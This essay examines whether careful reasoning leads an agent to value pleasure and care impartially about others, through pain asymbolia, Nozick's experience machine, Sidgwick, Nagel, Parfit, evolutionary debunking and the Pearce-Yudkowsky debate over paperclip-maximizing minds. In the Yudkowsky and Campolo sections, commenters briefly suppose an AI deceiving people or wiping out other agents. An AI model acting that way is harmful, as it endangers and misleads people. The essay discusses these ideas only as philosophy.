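People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. Hewitt describes similar reports from people who have taken morphine and people with damage to certain parts of the brain. The philosopher Richard Hall thinks the unpleasantness of pain is a dislike of the sensation, which is a separate state of mind. He takes such reports to show that unpleasantness isn't a quality of the sensation itself.

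Street argues against moral realists by imagining someone who enjoys a sensation that most people find painful. If realists say the sensation is bad in itself, they must say it is bad even for this person, which is hard to believe. They could instead say that a sensation only counts as pain if the person reacts against it, but then its badness seems to depend on the person's attitude.

Hewitt answers that badness belongs to a further feeling that usually accompanies the sensation. The man who enjoys the sensation doesn't have this feeling, so nothing bad is happening to him. She thinks taste works similarly. Someone who at first finds olives disgusting may later enjoy them, though the taste itself may be the same.

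The reports are therefore compatible with the view that suffering is bad in itself, and with Hall's view that morphine leaves the sensation but removes the dislike of it. They count against the simplest version of step 2, however, because a being that felt every cut and burn without minding would know what pain sensations were like but would not learn from them that pain is bad.

### Why trust only pleasure?

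Other feelings also make things seem good or bad. When a man pushes to the front of a queue, the people he passed may feel wronged. In the comments on *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Carl Shulman asked whether the case for trusting good feelings applied equally to anger and the sense of fairness.

Jonatas Müller answered that an angry person can be certain only of feeling angry. The anger was provoked by something in the outside world, which the person may have misunderstood. For example, a friend may have been keeping the man's place in the queue. The goodness of a good feeling, by contrast, concerns only the feeling itself.

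That is a real difference, but it doesn't cover every case. Shulman replied that people also directly experience approval when they think about an equal society. If they are only imagining the society, they can't be wrong about what it is like. Jonatas Müller said that equality still needs a justification, and that he values it because it tends to produce good feelings. But pleasure needs a justification too, unless feeling good is enough to show that something is good. If it is, it is unclear why the approval people feel for equality doesn't also show that equality is good.

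Jonatas Müller also calls desires errors if they don't lead to good feelings. Shulman pointed out that one could equally call a desire an error because it doesn't help someone have more descendants. Both standards relate to how people came to have their desires, but neither shows that a person who wants something else is mistaken.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known test of whether pleasure is the only good. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank and believe it is real. Nozick thought we would have reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

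Carlsmith tells a story about Phoebe, a physicist who strongly prefers real life with her family to a somewhat more pleasant life in a machine, and who has signed a statement saying so. Her neighbour Allan drugs her, puts her in a machine, and replaces her with an unconscious android that her family will never be able to tell apart from her. Phoebe now has more pleasure, but the people she talks to are simulations, and her theories are false even about the physics of the simulated world. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees this and thinks Allan has done something terribly wrong.

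Jonatas Müller gives two explanations of why the machine seems bad. The machine stops people from doing things that would improve their own or others' feelings later, and pleasure is only a small part of the range of good feelings. If a colleague finished Phoebe's work and the machine gave her feelings of love, curiosity and meaning, neither explanation would apply, but many people would still agree with Wendell.

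Hedonists can say that Wendell is relying on a useful rule of thumb, since drugging and imprisoning people nearly always causes misery. They can also say, as Sinhababu does, that such intuitions come from unreliable sources. This is consistent, but it makes the case for hedonism depend heavily on Sinhababu's claim that no other source of moral belief is reliable.

Wendell's main complaint is that Allan overrode Phoebe's decision. Overriding it could be wrong even if her life in the machine were better for her. The story is therefore a stronger objection to the view that only pleasure matters than to the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go well.

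People may also refuse to plug in because they prefer what they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Nearly nine in ten of those told that their real life was in prison chose to stay, compared with about half of those told nothing about their real life. This suggests that attachment to the familiar explains part of the reluctance to plug in. But about half of those told nothing would have left without any promise of more pleasure, so contact with reality seems to matter to some people.

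Such answers can't settle what is good. People may want things that aren't good for them, and a hedonist can say that those who would leave are making a mistake. But the hedonist then needs a separate argument for that claim.

### Emotions as a source of many values

Christine Tappolet argues in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016) that emotions are a kind of perception of value, a view close to de Sousa's. When you admire a nurse, for example, she seems admirable. Mark Johnston similarly argues that feelings can reveal what is appealing about things themselves. On views like these, you learn something about a song from the pleasure you take in it.

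Sinhababu agrees with part of this. He says that to feel guilty about an action is to perceive it as wrong, and that such perceptions can be mistaken. For example, a conservative upbringing may be the only reason a man feels guilty about loving another man. But Sinhababu also claims that feelings are accurate about whatever resembles them. Together, these views imply that all moral feelings are ultimately about pleasure and displeasure.

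Without that claim, emotions could reveal many values. Guilt might show that breaking a promise is wrong even when nobody suffers, and admiration might show that courage is good even when it fails. A being that reasoned carefully about all its emotions would correct some of them, for example if it learned that an insult was an accident or that it admired someone for something he hadn't done. But it would have no obvious reason to conclude that pleasure was the only good. Affect and accurate reasoning would then lead to pluralism, the view that several different things are good in themselves.

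Moral disagreement is a serious problem for pluralists. Telemachus, for example, may well have felt that the servant women deserved to die. People who disagree about the colour of a coat usually end up agreeing after they look at it again outside, but people who disagree about punishment can check the facts, consider each other's position, and still feel differently. If pluralists trust only the emotions that support what they already believe, Sinhababu can fairly ask why anyone else should trust those emotions.

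Carlsmith rejects introspective hedonism but grants that our convictions about the value of pleasure and pain are unusually strong, especially the conviction that pain is bad. This is a good reason to think that suffering matters, but not that it is the only thing that matters, since someone can be almost certain that agony is bad and still fairly confident that betrayal is bad too.

If emotions can be accurate or inaccurate about value, the paperclip program that feels pleasure may be wrong about the value of paperclips, as someone with a moth phobia is wrong about the danger of moths. The person with the phobia has other feelings and beliefs about danger that can help correct the fear, but a program that felt only delight in paperclips would have no other feelings to compare it with, so careful reasoning might not be enough to correct the error.

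## Is it a mistake in reasoning to favour oneself?

Suppose Nora must choose between an hour of pain for herself and two hours of equally intense pain for a stranger. Nobody will find out what she chose, and she won't feel guilty. She has accepted step 2, so she believes her own pain is bad. If she lets the stranger suffer, most people would call her selfish, and step 3 implies that she has also reasoned badly.

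Nora might have a false belief, for example that strangers feel pain less than she does, but she could make the same choice without one. She might be a rational egoist, who holds that each person has reason to promote only their own good. She can then agree that the stranger's pain will hurt as much as hers, and that the stranger has every reason to hope she chooses differently. Similarly, a chess player wants to win while knowing that her opponent has an equally good reason to want to win.

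There are also positions between egoism and impartiality. Suppose Nora multiplies her own pain by some number m before comparing it with other people's. She will take the hour of pain if m is less than 2. If she is impartial, m is 1 and she takes it. If m is 5, she refuses the hour here, but she would still accept an hour of pain to save the stranger from a whole day of it, because 5 is less than 24. If she is an egoist, no amount of pain for the stranger would be enough to make her accept the hour. Step 3 requires m to be exactly 1, so an argument could refute egoism and still allow Nora to give herself some priority.

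### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick (1907) held in *The Methods of Ethics* that "from the point of view of the universe" one individual's good is no more important than any other's. He concluded that each of us has a duty to care about other people's good as much as our own, unless theirs is smaller, or we are less sure what it is or whether we can bring it about. He also thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, so it would make no difference if the stranger were a dog in equal pain. None of his exceptions applies to Nora's choice, so on his view she ought to take the hour.

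He treated this principle as an axiom, something a careful reasoner can see to be true without deriving it from anything else. *The Point of View of the Universe*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, lists his four tests for an axiom. It must be clear and precise, survive careful reflection, be consistent with the other axioms, and win the agreement of equally competent people.

Rational egoism seemed to Sidgwick just as well founded, although the two principles conflict in cases like Nora's. He called this problem the dualism of practical reason and never solved it. *A More Reasonable Ghost* describes him as concluding with dismay that practical reason seems to be "divided against itself".

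Nora can accept Sidgwick's axiom as he words it. She agrees that her pain is no more important than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, but she asks why she should decide from that point of view. Similarly, a tenant can agree that her rent is too low from her landlord's point of view without offering to pay more.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the philosopher Roger Crisp (2025) defends a weaker principle, which says that if all else is equal, we have some reason to bring about as much happiness as possible. He thinks no reasonable person can deny this principle, since it allows other reasons to outweigh that one. Nora would then have some reason to spare the stranger, but she might have a stronger reason to spare herself. Crisp and Derek Parfit both think Sidgwick overlooked this possibility.

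### Seeing oneself as one person among others

Thomas Nagel argued against egoism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose a man is standing on Nora's foot and knows it. She will probably wish that he would move, and also think he has a reason to, because he is hurting her. But if her pain gives him a reason, his pain would give her one too, since the only thing special about her pain is that it is hers.

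Nagel thinks that someone who treats her pain as a reason only for herself fails to see herself as one person among others. Nora can describe her choice without saying which person she is, as a choice between an hour of pain for one woman and two hours for somebody else. Nagel argues that if she fully accepts that she is that woman, she should be able to conclude from this description that the woman's pain is something to prevent, just as she does when she thinks of it as hers. She must then conclude the same about the other person's pain. Nagel compares a person who can't draw these conclusions to a solipsist, who believes that only their own mind exists.

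Nora can reply that she sees two people, each with a reason to avoid their own pain, and that she happens to be one of them. Nagel would object that this thought doesn't move her to do anything until she remembers which one she is. But a lot of useful knowledge doesn't move people to act until they realize it is about them. If Nora hears that the woman in seat 14 has left her bag on the train, she won't run back for it until she realizes that seat 14 was hers. She can therefore reject Nagel's premise that a conclusion about what to do must have the same force when she leaves out who she is. To be consistent, she also has to stop resenting the man standing on her foot, though she can still push him off. Few people could manage that, so Nagel's argument works better against ordinary selfish people than against a thorough egoist.

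Nagel later accepted, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that some reasons apply only to particular people. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but his desire doesn't give other people a reason to help him. Nagel still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to stop it, which is close to Hewitt's view.

Parfit challenged egoism by comparing who has a pain with when it occurs. Suppose Nora must choose between having an hour of pain today and two hours next year. An egoist will usually advise her to take the hour today, because it doesn't matter when a pain occurs. But Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) explain in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that we can then ask the egoist why it matters who has the pain.

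Parfit came to think that this argument has some force but isn't decisive, because people are separate in a way that the parts of one life are not. Nora benefits if she suffers today to avoid a worse pain next year, but she gets nothing in return if she suffers in the stranger's place. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that this objection appeals to the self-favouring intuitions whose reliability is in question.

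### Is there a separate self to favour?

Parfit's best-known argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is about whether identity is as important as egoists assume. He imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different healthy body. Applied to Nora, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have survived the loss of half their brain. So if surgeons transplanted one half of Nora's brain and destroyed the other, she could survive as the person who received it.
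2. If the surgeons transplant both halves successfully, two people wake up with her memories and character.
3. These are two different people, so they can't both be Nora. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is Nora.
4. But each of them has everything that the single survivor had. It would be strange for Nora to regard the second success as equivalent to her death.
5. So what matters to her about the future isn't whether someone in it is Nora. It is whether someone has the right psychological links to her, such as memories, intentions and character.

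These links can be strong or weak, and Parfit thinks concern for one's own future may reasonably vary with them. A boy who takes up smoking, for example, may care little about the old man who will get ill. Parfit also denies that identity depends on some deep further fact, such as having the same soul. In a passage Crisp quotes, Parfit says his life used to seem like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared and he felt less cut off from other people.

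This doesn't make Nora impartial. Suppose she cares about future people in proportion to how strongly they are linked to her now. Her pain next week has a weight of 1, her pain in forty years has a weight of 0.3, and the stranger's pain has a weight of 0. If her hour of pain would come in forty years, she compares 1 × 0.3 with 2 × 0 and still lets the stranger suffer. Her doubts about identity have made her less prudent without making her care more about the stranger. To become impartial, she needs a reason to give the stranger's pain more weight.

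Parfit can fairly say that if the boundary between people is less deep than it seemed, it is harder to believe that it justifies caring only about oneself. But as Crisp points out, an egoist doesn't have to believe in a soul. She can think of herself as a series of connected experiences and try to make that series go as well as possible. She could even accept that both people who wake up after the operation matter to her, and still feel nothing for anyone else.

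Jonatas Müller goes further than Parfit in claiming that the lasting self is an illusion. In *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, he supports this claim with "open/empty individualism", but these are two views, and the difference between them matters to someone who cares only about herself. Open individualists think there is only one subject of experience, who is everybody, while empty individualists think no subject lasts beyond a moment.

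| View | Whose pain is at stake in Nora's choice? | What should she do if she cares only about herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary view | The hour is hers and the two hours are the stranger's | Let the stranger suffer |
| Open individualism | All of it is hers | Take the hour |
| Empty individualism | None of the future pain belongs to the Nora who is choosing | Self-interest gives no answer |

Open individualism, the view that there is only one subject, implies that even an egoist should be impartial. But Nora has an obvious reason to reject this view, since she won't feel the stranger's pain. An open individualist will answer that Nora can't now feel next year's pain either, yet she expects it to be hers. However, the woman who feels that pain will remember Nora's life and have developed from Nora's body, whereas the stranger won't. Parfit's argument relies on such links, and they are hard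 to reconcile with Jonatas Müller's claim that Nora's future self is no more closely related to her than anyone else is.

Crisp now finds something like empty individualism, which he associates with Buddhism, more plausible than he used to. He thinks this view damages egoism more than utilitarianism. If there are only moments of consciousness, it is hard to say what would be good for Nora over her life, but we can still say that less pain would be better. He adds that we may then have to give up talk of actions and reasons too. In that case, one hour of pain would still be better than two, but nobody would have a reason to act on that.

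### Is favouring oneself a kind of bias?

Carl Shulman raised another difficulty by asking why Jonatas Müller trusts the direct feeling that pleasure is good but rejects the equally direct impression that we persist through time. Jonatas Müller's answer about anger could also apply here, because the impression of having existed yesterday is partly about the past and so could be mistaken.

Shulman's second objection is harder to meet. If pleasure and pain have a special status because we experience them directly, each organism seems to have better grounds for favouring itself, since it experiences only its own. Jonatas Müller replies that to act at all, an organism must rely on a model of the world, and that an accurate model gives no special place to that organism's viewpoint. He calls this the "God's-eye view", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher David Pearce. His small discount for uncertainty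 about other people's feelings makes little difference to Nora. If she is 95% sure that the stranger feels anything, she should count the stranger's two hours as 0.95 × 120 = 114 minutes, still much more than her own 60. Her doubt would change the decision only in a close case, such as 60 minutes for her against 62 for the stranger, which she would count as about 59.

This reply assumes that an agent with an accurate picture of the world must also care about everyone in it. One commenter on the essay agreed that there is no logical basis for privileging one's own viewpoint, but said there is none for not privileging it either. Another answered that he isn't objectively more important than other people, so he shouldn't believe that he is. That is a good reason to avoid the belief, but Nora doesn't hold it. A football fan can want her team to win without believing that it deserves to, or that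 its victory would be better for the world.

Another argument from the comments, that a machine that wants to become more rational must learn to dislike "bias and partiality", rests on a similar confusion. It doesn't distinguish partiality that distorts beliefs from partiality that affects only aims. A judge who believes her son is innocent only because he is her son has misread the evidence, but she needn't misread anything to buy him a coat and not buy one for the boy next door. A machine could eliminate the first kind of partiality and keep the second. A third commenter asked which part of the program would fail if someone built a robot that used its own viewpoint. Jonatas Müller didn't identify one, but answered that such a robot wouldn't be generally superintelligent by his definition.

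### Does evolution explain away egoism?

If egoism and benevolence both seem self-evident, it may help to ask where these intuitions came from. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that its source has nothing to do with whether it is true. Sharon Street argues that if value is objective, evolution debunks all our beliefs about it, since evolution favoured whatever beliefs helped our ancestors reproduce.

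In reply, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, turn part of this argument against egoism:

1. An intuition gives little support to a belief if evolution would have produced it whether or not the belief was true.
2. Evolution would have led people to favour themselves, because those who did tended to survive and reproduce.
3. Evolution would not have led people to think that a stranger's good counts as much as their own. Acting on that belief would have used up time and resources that they could have spent on themselves and their families.
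4. Many people believe it all the same. The best explanation is that reasoning evolved to solve practical problems, and that creatures who can reason also discover some truths that don't help them survive.
5. The axiom of benevolence therefore keeps its support while egoism loses it, which resolves Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality.

They also point to leading thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions who have endorsed something like the axiom. Crisp objects that these traditions mostly base kindness on people's roles or on returning favours, and that an egoist could also cite them in support of a reasonable degree of self-love.

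We wouldn't expect evolution to produce pure egoists either. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, argues that egoism is no more open to debunking than benevolence. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he wouldn't die to save one brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins, because a brother shares about half of his genes and a cousin about an eighth. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that evolution favours care for relatives, but reply that looking after yourself also usually helps your genes spread, while sacrificing for strangers usually doesn't. Their reply fits Nora's case, which involves no relatives.

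Evolution doesn't fully explain the egoist's position. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that evolution may well explain why we think we have a reason to look after ourselves, but that utilitarians also believe we have this reason. Egoists make the more extreme claim that we have no other reasons. Most people reject this claim, and evolution may explain why, because outright egoists probably did badly in the small groups in which our ancestors lived.

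An egoist can also reject the first premise of the debunking argument. Crisp notes that we don't doubt that 7 + 5 = 12, even though evolution may have given us the ability to do arithmetic because it was useful. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that false moral beliefs might have been useful to our ancestors, whereas false arithmetic would not have been. Although this is a real difference, they call their argument against egoism "persuasive but not decisive".

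Crisp has since moved towards their side. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings throw away something valuable for no reason, and another where they sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to whose good it is. He now finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. His judgement is plausible, but it supports the claim that being unselfish is rational, not that being selfish is irrational. Nora's choice is better compared with a third planet, where everyone looks after themselves and knows that everyone else does the same. Its inhabitants may be unpleasant without making any mistake in reasoning.

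### Does the argument also debunk the badness of pain?

Kahane mainly objects that the argument proves too much. The axiom requires Nora to give the stranger's good the same weight as her own, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To apply it to her choice, she also has to believe that pain is bad. Evolution easily explains that belief because, as Street says, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

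If an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine a belief, de Lazari-Radek and Singer lose their grounds for thinking that pain is bad, and the axiom then gives Nora no reason to prefer one hour of pain to two. If it isn't enough, they can't use one to reject the egoist's intuition. Some ideas about what is good might not be undermined in this way, such as the idea that the best life is one of celibate communion with God. But a utilitarianism based on these ideas would be very different from Singer's.

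In their original paper, de Lazari-Radek and Singer answered briefly that if evolution debunked every theory of well-being, this would show only that none had an advantage over the others, not that they were all false. Kahane compares this to the members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is so great. If they discover that they all admire him because somebody brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than resume the argument.

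De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that careful reasoning independently confirms that pain is bad, or that we may rely on a conviction this strong. But Kahane points out that people who favour themselves and their families can say the same about their own convictions. A third option is to give up the idea that value is objective. Pain could then be bad because we hate it, even if evolution explains why we hate it. But most people also care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, so a morality based on our attitudes would probably not be impartial.

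Another defence separates wanting to avoid pain from judging that it is bad in itself. Evolution had to produce only the first, since a fox can flee a fire without judging that pain is bad. *Out Of Their Depth?* (2023), an essay critical of de Lazari-Radek and Singer, attributes this kind of defence to them and raises two objections. First, people easily confuse the two attitudes, so the judgment may be a by-product of the desire to avoid pain. Second, if the two are separate, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can't infer that pain is bad from the fact that everyone is motivated to avoid it.

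Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends them differently. He agrees that a creature that already hates pain gains little by also believing that pain is bad, but he asks where the hatred came from. Kahane and Street seem to assume that injuries have always hurt, but perhaps they didn't hurt our earliest ancestors. Creatures whose injuries happened to hurt would then have survived better, but only because they already hated pain. Bramble suggests that they hated it because it is bad, and that even simple creatures can be aware of this in some way.

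Bramble admits that our hatred of pain and pain's link with injury could have evolved together, which would restore Kahane's argument. He thinks this unlikely, because any feeling could then have warned us of injury, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. But this impression is part of what Kahane thinks evolution can explain, so Bramble needs some independent reason to trust it.

Step 2 would provide one if introspection reveals that pain is bad. Kahane considers this reply and says that knowing what pain is like is not the same as perceiving that it is bad. This is also the main difficulty for introspective hedonism. Even if Nora can perceive that pain is bad, she can examine only her own pain this way. Bramble likewise concludes that pain is bad for the one who feels it, and Nora can accept this about the stranger's pain and still choose to spare herself.

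## Does understanding another's pain make one want to stop it?

According to David Pearce, Nora would let the stranger suffer because she can examine only her own pain. If she knew the stranger's pain as intimately as her own, she would want to prevent it just as much. On this version of step 3, people favour themselves out of ignorance, and a mind that knew everything would not favour itself.

### Pearce's argument

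*Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which a user called crazy88 co-wrote for LessWrong, introduces the theory of rational choice. One of its examples of a rational agent is Jane, who chooses a hamburger. Pearce, a vegan, objected in the comments that Jane had ignored the cow. He later collected his side of the discussion in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). His argument goes roughly like this:

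1. Jane would enjoy a hamburger slightly more than a veggie burger. The cow has a far stronger preference not to have its throat slit.
2. Jane feels her own preference but not the cow's. This is a limit on what she can know directly, and it doesn't make her preference more important.
3. People already accept this about their own futures, for example when they save for old age.
4. A mind without this limit would grasp the cow's terror as though it were its own. Terror and agony are disturbing by nature, so no mind can fully grasp them and remain indifferent.
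5. Such a mind would therefore act on the stronger preference, whoever has it.

Pearce calls a mind like this a full-spectrum superintelligence. It knows both the physical facts about a suffering animal, such as what its nerves are doing, and what the suffering is like. He accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and people into paperclips without knowing what this meant for them. But he doubts that a machine so ignorant of a basic feature of the world deserves to be called superintelligent.

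The third point repeats Parfit's comparison between other people and one's own future, and an egoist can answer it the same way. The fourth point is new. Nagel and Singer give Nora reasons to care about the stranger, while Pearce predicts that she would care if she understood the stranger's pain.

He compares the paperclip-maker to an inventor building a perpetual motion machine, who would stop if he understood the second law of thermodynamics. But the inventor would stop because he wants a machine that works and has learned he can't have one. A paperclip-maker that learns about agony doesn't learn that paperclips are impossible to make. To stop, it would have to learn something that gave it a new aim, and the inventor's case doesn't show how knowledge could do that.

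### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who founded LessWrong, answered that he used to hold a view like Pearce's but had rejected it in 2003. He thinks happiness seems worth having in itself because introspection misleads us. In his view, your brain contains information that makes you pursue happiness, but when you look inward, you can't see that this is a fact about your own motivation, so the pull looks like a property of happiness. You then imagine that any other mind that fully understands happiness would feel the same pull.

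A new father might make a similar mistake that is easier to spot. He may find his baby so adorable that he can't imagine anyone seeing her clearly and feeling nothing, but a crocodile with excellent eyesight could.

Yudkowsky also described how a mind without this pull could work. It is a program with an accurate model of which actions lead to which results. It estimates how many paperclips each action would produce and takes the action with the highest number. It uses the same method to decide whether to alter its own code. It can predict what people in pain will do without giving itself a capacity for pain. To show that such a machine is impossible, Pearce would have to explain why a superintelligence couldn't estimate numbers of paperclips, or why nobody could connect the estimates to its motors.

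Pearce replied that it would be momentous if this machine ever discovered consciousness, and he asked how its goals could survive the discovery. He said that intelligent beings re-examine their assumptions when they meet surprising evidence. But the machine's goal isn't an assumption about the world that evidence could disprove. Another commenter pointed out that facts about human feelings would help the machine predict or deceive people.

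Pearce's argument works better against a paperclip-maker that has feelings. He imagines conditioning a man to find paperclips supremely valuable. If surgeons then cut the connections between the man's pleasure centres and his cortex, he would stop caring about paperclips. An intelligent man would learn this about himself and realize that the value had come from the pleasure. Yudkowsky could set this case aside because his machine feels no pleasure, but the argument applies to the program that delights in paperclips.

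Even there, it proves less than Pearce wants. A mother's love for her son also depends on connections in her brain. If she learned that surgeons could cut them and leave her indifferent to him, she wouldn't conclude that only her own pleasure had ever mattered, and she would probably avoid the surgery.

### Bliss without desire

Pearce also objected that people can feel happy without motivation, which shouldn't be possible if the appeal of happiness is only the mind's view of its own motivation. People say that heroin produces bliss without any desire, and he says a similar state results from shutting down the brain's dopamine system and stimulating its opioid receptors. Berridge studied this separation of liking from wanting in rats.

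Yudkowsky was less confident here and offered two answers. A person on heroin may want nothing at the time, but thinking about the bliss afterward makes them want more of it. He asked in what sense the brain would be treating an experience as positive if the experience created no preference for repeating it. He then imagined a "superBuddhist" who can no longer desire or choose anything, even which thought to think next. He suspected that this person couldn't be happy either. Outsiders would think otherwise because they imagine being in that state while still having their own desires.

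The first answer is reasonable, but the second more or less assumes the theory that Pearce is questioning. If bliss without desire is possible, Yudkowsky's account of happiness needs changing. But Pearce would have a bigger problem, because his argument requires that knowing how a state feels motivates whoever knows it. The heroin user knows bliss from the inside and isn't motivated at all. A paperclip-maker that came to know bliss in this way might also feel no motivation to pursue it and carry on making paperclips.

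Pearce could reply that his argument rests mainly on agony, which is harder to imagine without a wish for it to stop. In another comment, he granted that if a superintelligent paperclip-maker is feasible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true. He was confident mainly about minds that already feel pleasure and pain.

### Two questions about feeling and knowing

A commenter whom Pearce addressed as Rob thought much of this dispute was about how minds work, and he separated two questions. The first is whether a mental state can feel the same but have different effects on what someone wants and does. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels like ours but makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. The madman doesn't want to get rid of it. Some philosophers think such a state wouldn't be pain.

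In *Painful Reasons*, O'Sullivan and Schroer argue that pain has its usual effects because it hurts, and that theories defining pain by its effects get this backwards. This helps Pearce in one way, since it treats hurting as more than a label for avoidance. But if hurting causes the wish for relief, something could conceivably block the wish while the hurting remains, as in Lewis's madman. Pearce's claim is safer if the wish for relief is part of the pain, because then nobody can feel pain without it.

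Rob's second question is whether a mind has to undergo a state to know everything about it. Pearce says that nobody understands bats without knowing what echolocation is like, and that the same is true of suffering. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that it is agonizing, how long it lasts and what relieves it. She would presumably learn something if she had one. But perhaps a mind could represent that knowledge without suffering, or through some other experience.

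Even if a mind had to suffer to understand pain, the suffering might stay in one part of it. Rob raised the possibility of an "affective black box", which models feelings without letting them affect the rest of the mind's thinking. An engineer could then let a paperclip-maker learn all about agony while its decisions still depended only on paperclips.

Pearce therefore needs the less convenient answer to both questions. Full knowledge must require feeling, and the feeling must reach whatever controls action.

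Pearce also needs understanding another's pain to make one want to stop it, which neither question covers. If a helmet gave Nora an exact copy of the stranger's pain, she would want the pain she felt to stop, but she could stop it by taking off the helmet. Pearce says that if a psychopath could represent a victim's experience as literally his own, harming the victim would be like harming himself. That would deter him only while he couldn't avoid the copy, and it would give him the same self-interested motive as a thief who is afraid of being caught.

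Pearce would answer that anyone who reaches for the helmet still suffers from an "egocentric illusion", the sense that the world is centred on oneself, and that a full-spectrum superintelligence would know the stranger's pain continues after the copy ends. But Nora already knows that. If this knowledge has to motivate her by itself, then the copy of the pain is not what makes her want to stop the stranger's pain, and Pearce has to rely on Nagel's argument.

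### Campolo's two buttons

In *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally* (2025), Michele Campolo defends a similar claim without requiring anyone to feel another being's pain. He describes how a creature with good and bad feelings might develop:

1. True beliefs usually help it to get what feels good, so it learns to reason reliably and to act on its conclusions.
2. It notices that intense suffering and happiness seem more important than other things.
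3. It works out that other beings can feel the same way.
4. It concludes that their suffering is worth preventing too, and acts on this.

Campolo supports the last step with a pair of choices. In the first, you will suffer a lot unless you press a button. You feel no fear while you decide, and you know you wouldn't later think the suffering had been worthwhile. The second choice is the same except that a stranger will suffer. If you don't press the button, you will feel no guilt, no distress on the stranger's behalf and no cruel pleasure. Campolo hopes that you press it both times. He says you aren't reacting to pain in either case, so you seem to have reached both decisions by much the same reasoning. He thinks a rational machine could reason this way too.

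He admits that this proves nothing by itself. The test is also easy, because pressing the button requires no sacrifice. Nora would press it if she gave the stranger's pain any weight, even a five-thousandth of the weight she gives her own. The example removes guilt and distress at the moment of choice, but readers still have whatever concern for others they acquired from their upbringing and years of ordinary sympathy. A thorough egoist would have no reason either to press the second button or to leave it alone.

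Campolo's standard for acting morally is deliberately loose. The agent must take other beings' experiences into account, favour good experiences over bad ones and be "relatively impartial", but this mostly rules out things nearly everyone would find terrible, such as killing many people for entertainment. The agent must also act well because of its own view of what matters. A robot that behaves well by chance doesn't qualify, nor does a four-year-old who only wants to avoid upsetting her strict parents. Someone who put their own family first could easily meet this standard, so Campolo's conclusion would still fall short of step 3.

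### What if nothing matters?

Campolo also considers a creature that suspects nothing matters. He argues that it should act as if suffering matters, because it loses nothing if suffering turns out not to matter. Suppose it is 95% confident that nothing matters and 5% confident that suffering does, and that it can prevent an amount of suffering worth 100. The expected value of helping is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

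The result can change if the creature thinks egoism might be true. Suppose helping would benefit others by 100 but reduce its own comfort by 10, and it is 45% confident that nothing matters, 50% confident that only its own welfare matters and 5% confident that everyone's does. The expected value of helping is 0.45 × 0 + 0.50 × (−10) + 0.05 × (100 − 10) = −0.5, so it won't help. In a later essay, Campolo guesses that agents with enough knowledge would find the moral view more convincing than the selfish one. The argument then depends on that guess, which may be right.

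One commenter objected that other people's bad experiences don't motivate us directly, as our own do. A tortured AI might learn only to avoid what was bad for itself, and perhaps to wipe out every other agent that could torture it again. Campolo replied that the AI could learn other things from other experiences, and that he never claimed all agents would reach morality equally easily. That is fair, but his title refers to "any conscious agent", so he needs a reason to think that the selfish lesson would always be temporary.

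Another commenter described a stamp-collecting machine with a perfect model of reality. It calculates how many stamps each possible output would produce and chooses the output that would produce the most. It knows all the moral facts, if there are any, and that stamps don't matter much. Campolo answered that his argument concerns conscious agents, and that this machine's knowledge doesn't seem to affect its behaviour the way a conscious agent's does.

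But it isn't clear that consciousness makes the difference. In his later essay, Campolo allows that an agent designed to produce paperclips might recognize other things as more important and still make paperclips, if its reasoning about anything but paperclips couldn't affect its actions. His claim there is about agents that can reason freely about what matters and act on their conclusions. The claim is much more plausible for those agents, largely because it assumes that such reasoning can affect what an agent does, as it can't in Yudkowsky's machine.

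Campolo wants people to test his claim by seeing whether an AI without moral instructions starts to act morally as it learns more. But he acknowledges that an AI trained on human writing will pick up human biases. If such an AI behaved well, it might only be following the morality it had read about.

### Knowing what someone feels and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something similar yourself. A dentist who recognizes a patient's distress from their grip on the chair has cognitive empathy, and a friend in the waiting room who winces at the sound of the drill has affective empathy.

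In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Daniel Batson and colleagues tested what people do when they can escape from someone else's distress. Forty-four female students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Half could leave after watching two of ten rounds, while the others had to watch all ten. The researchers also told some students that Elaine's values and interests were similar to theirs, and others that hers were quite different, because people tend to feel more concern for someone similar.

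| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% took her place | 64% took her place |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% took her place | 82% took her place |

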